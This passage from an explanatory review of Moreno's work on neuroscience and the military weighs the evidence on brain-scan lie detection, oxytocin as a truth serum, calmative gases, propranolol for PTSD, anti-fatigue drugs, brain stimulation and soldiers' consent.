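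The trial court had accepted that the method was testable and that scientific journals had published studies of it. But Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability* explains that nobody knew the method's error rate in real life. The appeals court agreed that the jury should not hear the evidence. Researchers had tested the method only on invented crimes and on people aged 18 to 50, and Semrau was 63. His lawyers had not told the prosecution about the scans beforehand, so prosecutors could not suggest questions.

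A test that wrongly accuses most truthful people could still be useful if it rarely clears a liar. Stanford Law School's *Neuroimaging Evidence in Criminal Cases* cites a 2009 mock-crime study whose results suggested that fMRI might help to rule out an innocent suspect, though not to identify a guilty one. This is the strongest argument for the technology, but it holds only if liars haven't learned to defeat the test by moving a toe at the right moment.

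Neither company's method has gained acceptance in court. *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* (2024) found that American judges had refused fMRI evidence in all three cases it examined, but described both companies as still advertising scans. By the time of the Semrau appeal, Cephos was also selling DNA analysis and private detective work.

### Brain fingerprinting

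"Brain fingerprinting" tests whether a person recognises something, so it does not depend on the person lying or feeling nervous. It uses the P300, the same EEG response that DARPA's threat-detection system uses. An examiner prepares three kinds of words or phrases: details of the crime that only someone involved would know, facts the examiner has taught the person to look out for, and unrelated items. The person views them on a screen while scalp electrodes record the response.

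The taught facts should produce a P300 in anyone, and the unconnected items should not. Someone who knows about the crime should respond to its details as they do to the taught facts, while to anyone else the details look like more unconnected items. A computer resamples the recordings 1,000 times and counts how often the response to the crime details is closer to the response to the taught facts than to the response to the unconnected items. If this happens in at least 90 percent of the samples, the system reports that the person has the knowledge. If it happens in 30 percent or fewer, the system reports that the person lacks the knowledge. Anything in between counts as undecided.

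Lawrence Farwell, who invented brain fingerprinting, published studies with no wrong classifications. In one he offered $100,000 to anyone who could hide their knowledge, and nobody did. Other researchers got much worse results with similar tests, but he replied that they had not followed his procedure. Farwell had taken part in nearly all the research on his system until Afzali, Seren‐Grace and colleagues tested it independently in New Zealand (*Detection of concealed knowledge via the ERP‐based technique Brain Fingerprinting*, 2022). To rule out the same objection, they leased his equipment and had him train their testers.

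In tests on memorable events from their own or another student's life, the system classified 27 students correctly and one wrongly, and the researchers excluded three. It did much worse with 17 men on parole for serious crimes, classifying only eight correctly. It wrongly classified one man as knowing about another man's crime and gave no clear result for three more. Three others could not complete the test, and the researchers excluded two. The numbers are small, but parolees are closer than students to the people police would test. Afzali and colleagues concluded that the method was not yet the robust crime detector that earlier articles had claimed, though they thought it had considerable potential.

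It also has limits that better electronics cannot remove. A witness may recognise the same details as the criminal, and so may anyone who has read them in a newspaper. The examiner must also know the details and keep them secret. The technique could help confirm that a prisoner had been inside a particular safe house, but it can't reveal a plot the interrogator knows nothing about.

### Scanning crowds, and what governments use

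Moreno's boldest idea about brain reading, from his 2004 magazine article, was that if engineers could detect blood flow in the brain from a distance, authorities could put scanners in airports and question passengers whose brains showed signs of aggression. He thought this was "perhaps more within reach" than weapons that disrupt the brain with pulses of energy. He added that authorities anxious to look busy might not care whether the scanners worked.

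Nobody has publicly shown such a device. An fMRI scanner needs a person to lie still inside a powerful magnet, whose field weakens quickly outside it. Even the optical system that DARPA described in 2026 needs a fibre on the scalp. Like any screening test for something rare, a working airport scanner would also raise many false alarms, because passengers who are angry about a delay far outnumber hijackers.

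Governments have mostly kept using the older machine, the polygraph. US agencies use it in thousands of security checks a year, and in 2025 the Department of Homeland Security used it on its own staff to look for people leaking to the press. American lawmakers and courts have been more suspicious of it. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for judges, notes that since 1988 US law has barred almost all private employers from requiring lie detector tests, under a definition broad enough to include brain scanners. In 1998 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on polygraph evidence in military trials because its reliability was in doubt.

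Indian police laboratories have tested suspects with an EEG method meant to detect memories of a crime, but in 2010 the country's Supreme Court ruled that the test requires the suspect's consent. American courts have not yet decided whether a compulsory brain scan would violate the right against self-incrimination. Tennison and Moreno thought it arguably would, because a scan, unlike a fingerprint or blood sample, reveals the contents of a person's mind.

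### Oxytocin and enhanced interrogation

Other researchers hoped to make prisoners want to talk. The CIA and the Army both ran drug experiments in the 1950s, amid suspicions that North Korea and China were using hallucinogens on prisoners of war. Moreno recounts two deaths in 1953. Frank Olson, an Army anthrax expert, fell from a New York hotel window after the CIA had given him LSD without his knowledge. Harold Blauer, a tennis professional, died of a mescaline overdose in a psychiatric hospital that had a secret Army contract. The experiments produced no reliable truth drug.

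After the attacks of September 2001 the CIA turned to "enhanced interrogation". Its methods included keeping prisoners awake for days and waterboarding, which makes a person feel he is drowning. Barack Obama banned them in 2009, and a Senate committee concluded in 2014 that they had not been an effective way to get accurate information. The neuroscientist Shane O'Mara had suggested in 2009 that this was because prolonged extreme stress impairs the brain systems that retrieve the memories an interrogator needs.

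Moreno saw that a chemical might look like a humane alternative to harsh interrogation. The brain releases the hormone oxytocin when people are in trusting relationships. In his 2006 interview with Burke, he asked what would happen if interrogators could give such a chemical to detainees at Guantanamo "instead of waterboarding people". He said some would welcome it if innocent lives were at risk, while others would see a slippery slope. Police might want to use it at home, and enemies might use it on American agents. At an event for the first edition, the Center for American Progress reported that some people believed oxytocin could become "a kind of truth serum".

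The idea owed much to an experiment that Michael Kosfeld, Ernst Fehr and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2005. They gave male students a nasal spray of either oxytocin or a placebo and had them play a game for money. One player, the investor, could send some or all of his money to a stranger. The experimenters tripled whatever he sent, and the stranger decided how much to return, if anything. Of the 29 investors given oxytocin, 13 sent everything, compared with 6 of the 29 given the placebo. The hormone made no difference when a computer chose the return at random, with the same risk to the investor, so it seemed to affect trust rather than willingness to take risks.

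In 2020 Carolyn Declerck, Fehr and others published a much larger replication of that experiment, with 677 participants, and found that oxytocin had no effect on trust under conditions matching the original. Even if the original result had held, it would have been weak support for a truth drug. The investors were risking a little money with a stranger, whereas a prisoner under interrogation would have to trust a captor. Oxytocin also failed to make the strangers return more money.

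In 2011 Moreno told The Daily Pennsylvanian there was evidence that a shot of oxytocin would make people "more cooperative, more trusting and more compliant". But a year later, Tennison and Moreno wrote that oxytocin was "far from being confirmed as a truth serum" and that nobody should treat it as one without more evidence. The replication shows that the 2012 warning was right. Tennison and Moreno also pointed out that using oxytocin to break down a prisoner's defences might violate the Chemical Weapons Convention, because its definition of a toxic chemical includes anything that causes "temporary incapacitation". It is unclear whether someone who has only become more trusting is incapacitated in this sense.

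### Calmatives and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The convention matters much more for calmatives, drugs meant to sedate or incapacitate people without killing them. Police or soldiers would usually release them as a gas or spray. The best-known case began in October 2002, when Chechen separatists seized a Moscow theatre with about 800 people inside. After several days, Russian special forces pumped a gas through the ventilation system, waited for everyone to lose consciousness, then stormed the building and killed all the hostage-takers. According to the Boston Globe's *The Brain, Weaponized* (2012), more than 100 hostages, about one in eight, also died of overdoses.

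Russia said the gas was based on fentanyl, an opioid painkiller, but never named the exact compound. British chemists later found traces of two related drugs, carfentanil and remifentanil, in samples from survivors. Such drugs slow breathing as well as causing sleep. Troops filling a theatre with gas can't adjust the dose for each person or help them breathe, as an anaesthetist can. A concentration that reliably knocks out a healthy gunman may kill someone smaller or weaker, or someone sitting nearer the vent.

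The convention forbids states to use toxic chemicals as weapons, and a gas that only puts people to sleep still counts as toxic. But it makes an exception for "law enforcement including domestic riot control", so police may use tear gas on a crowd, although an army may not use it as a method of warfare. The Boston Globe called the exception for riot-control agents a "dangerous loophole" and said it probably covered the Moscow gas. However, an opioid doesn't fit the treaty's definition of a riot-control agent, whose effects must disappear soon after exposure ends. It was unclear whether the broader words "law enforcement" allowed police to use anaesthetics.

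In December 2021 the member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted, over Russia's opposition, to declare that spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with the treaty's law-enforcement exception. This is the closest states have come to the kind of limits Moreno wanted on the military use of brain science. The decision doesn't amend the treaty, and states can still make the drugs because hospitals need them. It also covers only drugs released into the air, so it doesn't apply to an interrogator who injects a prisoner.

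## Drugs and brain stimulation for soldiers

Moreno also asks what armies might do to the brains of their own troops. When the book was written, the US military wanted drugs that would keep soldiers awake or protect them from traumatic memories. It also paid for research on brain stimulation to improve mood, memory and learning. Stimulants keep tired people working for a day or two. Nobody has yet shown that the other methods help healthy soldiers enough to matter in the field, though some may help patients.

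### Propranolol and guilt

A frightening event makes the body release adrenaline, which helps the brain fix the event in long-term memory. This is normally useful, because people need to remember dangers. In 1989 the psychiatrist Roger Pitman suggested that too much adrenaline can make the memory so strong that it leads to post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), whose symptoms include flashbacks, nightmares and constant alertness to danger. Propranolol, a heart drug, blocks some of the receptors on which adrenaline acts. In experiments it weakened memory for emotional events, but nadolol, a similar drug that does not enter the brain, did not. In theory, a patient who takes propranolol will still remember the event but react to it less strongly.

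Doctors can give propranolol within hours of a traumatic event, before the memory has settled. They can also try it months or years later, by having the patient take the drug and then describe the trauma. *Therapeutic potential of propranolol in central nervous system disorders* (2026) summarises the theory behind this later treatment, which is that recalling a memory may make it unstable until the brain stores it again.

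Moreno relied on a small trial of early treatment, which Pitman, Sanders and colleagues (2002) reported in *Pilot Study of Secondary Prevention of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder with Propranolol*. They recruited 41 emergency patients, most of whom had just been in road accidents. Within six hours of the event, 18 started on propranolol and 23 on a placebo, and they continued for ten days before tapering off. A month later, among the patients who returned, the propranolol group averaged 27.6 on a scale of PTSD symptoms and the placebo group averaged 35.5, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. After three months the averages were almost the same, at 21.1 and 20.5.

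At three months, the patients also listened to recorded descriptions of their own accidents while the researchers measured their heart rate, sweating and facial muscle tension. None of the 8 propranolol patients reacted as people with PTSD do, compared with 6 of the 14 placebo patients. The difference was barely statistically significant, and only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the drug's favour. Nearly half of the original 41 patients had dropped out by then.

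In his 2006 article for the Center for American Progress, Moreno acknowledged that the one-month difference in symptoms was not significant and gave more weight to the physical reactions. He left out the nearly equal symptom scores at three months. He asked what would happen if soldiers took the drug before battle. It might spare them a lifetime of harrowing memories, but it might also stop them connecting horrific experiences with negative emotions. "Do we really want guilt-free soldiers?" he wrote, and he put the same question to Burke in their interview that year.

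The question only arises if propranolol can remove guilt, which the trial did not test. A person can feel guilty without a raised heart rate. The patients had also taken the drug after an accident, and few of them had reason to feel guilty about it. Giving it before combat would create other problems, because it slows the heart and can cause drowsiness.

Guilt can also be a symptom of PTSD. VA/DOD's *Management of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder and Acute Stress Disorder* (2023), the guideline for American military and veterans' doctors, lists persistent guilt and shame among the symptoms, along with distorted beliefs that lead people to blame themselves. Any successful treatment is therefore likely to relieve some guilt, and few people would object to that. Moreno's worry makes sense only for guilt that a soldier ought to feel, and no trial of propranolol has tried to separate that guilt from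 the guilt that is a symptom.

Later research has weakened the case that propranolol prevents PTSD. Army doctors had given the drug to some badly burned soldiers from Iraq and Afghanistan to slow their metabolism. McGhee, Maani and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of Propranolol on Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in Burned Service Members*, reviewed the soldiers' records and found PTSD in 10 of 31 who had received propranolol and 9 of 34 with similarly large burns who had not. The study is seriously limited because the propranolol group had worse injuries overall and the researchers did not know when each soldier had taken the drug. But it is one of the few studies of combat casualties, and it found no sign of a benefit.

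Cochrane's *Medicines for preventing post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, a 2022 review, found only three suitable trials of early propranolol with symptom scores at three months, covering 86 people. The results conflicted, and the reviewers concluded that the evidence did not support using any medicine to prevent PTSD. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of propranolol*, pooled seven trials with 251 participants and calculated that propranolol reduced the risk of a poor outcome by about a third. However, they mixed trials of prevention with trials of treatment for long-standing PTSD, so their figure does not show whether the drug prevents PTSD or whether it treats it. They also wrote that neither group in Pitman's pilot had abnormal physical reactions, when in fact six of the placebo patients did.

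Combining propranolol with recall looks more promising. Li and colleagues describe a Canadian trial in which it reduced symptoms more than a placebo did. In a French trial of 66 adults, both groups improved about equally during six weeks of treatment, but only the propranolol group kept improving over the next three months.

The largest study followed the Paris terrorist attacks of November 2015. Brunet, Durand-Zaleski and Maatoug (2025), in *Feasibility, Effectiveness, and Cost-utility of Implementing a Reconsolidation-Based Trauma Treatment*, let 332 adults choose between the usual treatment and six weekly sessions of recalling their trauma while on propranolol. At week seven, the 262 who chose propranolol scored about 5 points better on a symptom scale than the others. After a year, both groups had improved greatly and the difference between them was no longer significant. Because the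 patients chose their own treatment and there was no placebo, even the early advantage may not have come from the drug.

Propranolol is not part of the standard treatment that VA/DOD recommends. VA/DOD advises doctors to start with psychotherapy focused on the trauma, and to turn to certain antidepressants if a patient can't get it or doesn't want it. According to Guideline Central's *Management of PostTraumatic Stress Disorder and Acute Stress Disorder* (2023), there is not enough evidence to recommend for or against giving any drug immediately after a trauma. Moreno's question is not urgent in the case of propranolol, though it may matter one day for some other drug.

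### Staying awake

Militaries have much more experience with stimulants. Air forces have given crews amphetamines since the Second World War, and American pilots call them "go pills". Tennison and Moreno write that the pills became notorious after two American pilots in Afghanistan accidentally killed four Canadian soldiers and injured eight. Both pilots had taken the amphetamine Dexedrine. The drug may not have caused the mistake, because tired pilots also make bad decisions without it.

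Moreno wrote that by 2006 fighter pilots were replacing amphetamines with modafinil, a drug for narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep during the day. Modafinil is less likely to cause addiction, but it may not work any better. A 2008 report for the Army, which Tennison and Moreno cite, found that the two drugs were about equally good at reducing mental decline from fatigue on long missions.

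Evans, Gross and Shandler (2025), in *Enhancing Soldiers for Future Warfare*, write that modafinil lets pilots stay awake and vigilant for 60 hours without the side effects of amphetamines. But *Modafinil and methylphenidate for neuroenhancement in healthy individuals*, a 2010 review by Dimitris Repantis and colleagues, found that repeated doses of modafinil kept sleep-deprived people awake without stopping their thinking from getting worse. The drug may also have made them overconfident, a problem Canadian military researchers had reported in 1997 after keeping volunteers awake for 64 hours. In combat, overconfidence could be more dangerous than sleepiness, because a pilot who feels tired has a reason to be careful.

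DARPA wanted much more than this. Moreno's 2006 article describes a programme to let soldiers perform at a high level for three to five days without sleep or food, except perhaps high-nutrition pills. According to a blog review of the first edition, the book also covers a DARPA programme called Preventing Sleep Deprivation and an experimental drug, CX717. The drug had reversed the effects of a lost night's sleep in monkeys, but it did not help people working simulated night shifts in a study by researchers at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, published in 2007.

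That failure is a reason for caution about orexin-A, which Sam Deadwyler's team at Wake Forest University tested in monkeys with DARPA's support. His laboratory had also produced the encouraging monkey results for CX717. Orexin-A is a chemical that the brain makes to keep itself awake, and people with the most severe form of narcolepsy have very little of it. The team kept monkeys awake for 30 to 36 hours, then tested their memory by having them pick out a picture they had seen shortly before. A nasal spray of orexin-A brought their scores back to normal.

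No orexin spray for soldiers seems to have followed. In 2025 the drug company Takeda reported that a pill acting on one of the brain's orexin receptors had succeeded in large trials for narcolepsy. The patients in those trials lack orexin, so the pill replaces a missing signal. A healthy soldier awake for three days already has plenty of orexin and still needs sleep.

The methods now in use are much less unusual. The US Army's 2020 fitness manual advises soldiers to nap when they cannot get a full night's sleep, and covers the sensible use of caffeine. Prescription stimulants remain an option for crews on very long flights. These drugs can postpone sleep, but no drug has come close to replacing it for several days.

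### Stimulating the brain

In deep brain stimulation, one of the revised edition's new topics, a surgeon passes thin electrodes to a target several centimetres deep in the brain and connects them under the skin to a battery in the chest. The battery sends rapid pulses, which seem to interrupt abnormal rhythms in the surrounding tissue. Doctors have treated Parkinson's disease this way since the 1990s. *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation* (Moreno, Gross and colleagues, 2022) mentions evidence that the stimulation left some patients feeling alienated or less like themselves.

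Other methods work through the skull. In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a coil held against the head produces brief magnetic pulses, which create electric currents that make nerve cells fire in the brain tissue below. Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak, steady current between electrodes on the scalp. This current is too weak to trigger nerve cells, but it can make them slightly more or less likely to fire.

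In 2012 Tennison and Moreno described plans to build brain stimulation equipment into helmets. A sensor might detect that a soldier's concentration was failing, and a magnetic coil in the helmet or vehicle would stimulate the brain to correct the lapse. DARPA and the Army were also funding work on ultrasound, which can reach deeper into the brain than magnetic pulses and target a smaller area. Tennison and Moreno also wrote that transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) could improve learning and memory.

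Later research cast doubt on the claim about tDCS. In 2015 Jared Horvath, Jason Forte and Olivia Carter pooled studies of single sessions in healthy adults and found no reliable effect on thinking or memory. Other researchers objected to how the three combined the studies, but the dispute suggests that any benefit is small or depends heavily on the details.

In 2017 a Navy special operations commander still called for a brain stimulation device to improve performance, and Navy SEALs reportedly tested a headset from Halo Neuroscience at five sites. Moreno and colleagues report that the SEALs' performance improved, including when they were short of sleep, but give no trial data. A company that treats depression with the same kind of stimulation bought Halo in 2021.

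DARPA's own programmes after 2012 started with patients. SUBNETS, which began in 2013, aimed to build implants that would detect the brain activity behind depression, PTSD and similar illnesses and respond with stimulation. Researchers worked largely with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to locate their seizures. In 2018 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, reported on 25 such patients. Stimulating an area just above the eyes quickly improved mood in those who had been moderately or severely depressed.

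The San Francisco researchers later treated a woman with severe depression using an implant that stimulated her brain only when it detected a pattern linked to her symptoms. Her score on a depression scale fell from 33 to 14 soon after treatment began and below 10 some months later, which counts as remission. The result is impressive, but it comes from one patient who knew she was receiving treatment. Two earlier trials of conventional deep brain stimulation show why these limits matter. In the larger one, with 90 patients, 20 percent improved substantially with the current on and 17 percent with it off.

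RAM, short for Restoring Active Memory, aimed to help people with brain injuries. When it began, the main evidence that brain stimulation could improve memory came from a 2012 study in which stimulating the entorhinal cortex, a gateway to the brain's memory system, helped seven epilepsy patients remember locations. In 2016 RAM researchers stimulated the same region and the neighbouring hippocampus in 49 patients, and their memory got worse.

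The programme had more success when a computer timed the stimulation. At the University of Pennsylvania, 25 epilepsy patients learned lists of words while software monitored their brain activity for signs that they were about to fail to store a word. When it detected them, it stimulated the side of the brain. Recall improved by 15 percent, so someone who normally remembered 4 words from a list of 12 would average about 4.6. In 2023, the same group found a 19 percent improvement in eight people with brain injuries.

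Deadwyler and his colleagues at Wake Forest recorded the pattern of brain activity that accompanied correct answers in each of eight epilepsy patients, then played it back into the patient's hippocampus. They reported that memory improved by about 35 percent. All the patients had electrodes for medical reasons and many had poor memories, so the results give little idea of what an implant would do for a healthy soldier.

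The third programme, Targeted Neuroplasticity Training (TNT), was meant for healthy people from the start. Its researchers stimulated nerves outside the brain, especially the vagus nerve, which runs through the neck and has a branch in the ear. The signals prompt the brain to release chemicals that help it learn. DARPA wanted to speed up training in skills such as foreign languages by at least 30 percent. In a 2020 study, 36 English speakers learned to tell apart the tones of Mandarin Chinese. Mild stimulation of the ear improved their performance by about 13 percent, but only on the tones that were easier to learn.

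An Air Force study published in 2021 came closer to military conditions. Researchers kept 40 service members awake for 34 hours and stimulated the vagus nerve in half of them through the skin of the neck. The stimulated group reported less fatigue and did better at multitasking. This is probably the best evidence so far that stimulation could help healthy troops, but the study was small, and caffeine also helps tired people.

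Most of the service members and veterans who receive brain stimulation are patients. In a 2022 study of TMS for depression at US veterans' hospitals, 41 percent of those who completed an adequate course improved substantially, but the study had no comparison group. The 2023 guideline recommends neither TMS nor tDCS for PTSD, because there is too little evidence, and advises against vagus nerve stimulation. The use of these devices for enhancement seems to be mostly at the laboratory stage that UNIDIR described.

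### Whether soldiers can refuse

According to Morgan's review for Air University, Moreno discusses how governments might force soldiers to accept enhancements. The legal reason, according to a passage that Tennison and Moreno quote in their 2012 article, is that American military law requires soldiers to accept medical treatment that makes them fit for duty, and that the government has tended to defer to commanders in combat even over unproven treatments. Civilians may feel pressure to take a drug because their colleagues do, but soldiers can face punishment for disobeying an order.

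The rules on unapproved drugs are stricter than that passage suggests. Before the Gulf War, the FDA allowed the Pentagon to give troops unapproved protection against chemical and biological weapons without their consent. Under a law Congress passed in 1998, only the president can waive a soldier's right to refuse an unapproved drug, or an approved drug for an unapproved use, in a particular military operation. The current version requires the president to state in writing that asking for consent would be against the interests of national security. A federal judge enforced the law in 2003 by halting compulsory anthrax vaccination because the FDA had not properly approved the vaccine for inhaled anthrax.

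This protection has gaps. Once the FDA has approved a product for the intended purpose, commanders can order soldiers to take it, as they do with many vaccines. Pressure can also make a voluntary drug hard to refuse. The Air Force asked pilots to sign a form stating that they took Dexedrine by choice, but warned on the same form that a commander could declare a pilot who refused it unfit for the mission.

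There is still a good argument for compulsion. Commanders have a duty to bring their troops home alive, and a soldier who falls asleep on guard endangers everyone who depends on him. If a safe pill would keep him awake, refusing it risks other people's lives as well as his own. Moreno and colleagues compare enhancement with vaccination. When enough soldiers are better at their jobs, the whole force is less likely to fail, which protects most of its members even if an enhancement does nothing for the person who receives it.

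This argument depends on the enhancement working, and so far only stimulants have much evidence of that. The comparison with vaccines also leaves out how commanders may respond. An army that knows its pilots can stay awake for 40 hours may start planning 40-hour missions, which would remove the extra safety the pills were supposed to provide.

The 2022 article is mainly about research, where consent is easier to protect. Pentagon rules keep superior officers away when researchers recruit soldiers, and require an independent monitor. Moreno and his co-authors, whose work the Air Force funded, reject the view that soldiers are too vulnerable to volunteer for risky experiments. They argue that soldiers can make informed choices and may reasonably accept a personal risk for a military benefit, but that researchers must first show that the military needs the technology, not just that it might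 be useful. They criticise a 2019 Army consent form for a study of anti-fatigue drugs, which told volunteers only that they would contribute to knowledge about possible military uses.

According to the article, artificial intelligence makes informed consent harder. A stimulator controlled by a learning system can change its behaviour as it adapts to the user, so researchers cannot fully describe the risks in advance. The article does not settle the problem Moreno raised in the book, because a soldier who has the right to leave an experiment may not be able to refuse the same device once it becomes standard equipment.

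Experts are uneasy about enhancement in general. Evans and colleagues surveyed 149 specialists in fields such as ethics, neuroscience and military technology, showing each eight hypothetical medical interventions. The features that made the specialists more likely to call an intervention an enhancement, such as surgery or abilities beyond the human norm, mostly made them less likely to find it acceptable. They were more favourable to treatments for injuries and to reversible changes.

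The drugs in Moreno's book are hard to classify as treatment or enhancement. Modafinil restores some of an exhausted pilot's alertness, and propranolol taken before battle would be an attempt to prevent an illness in a healthy soldier. A commander could describe either use as keeping soldiers fit for duty.
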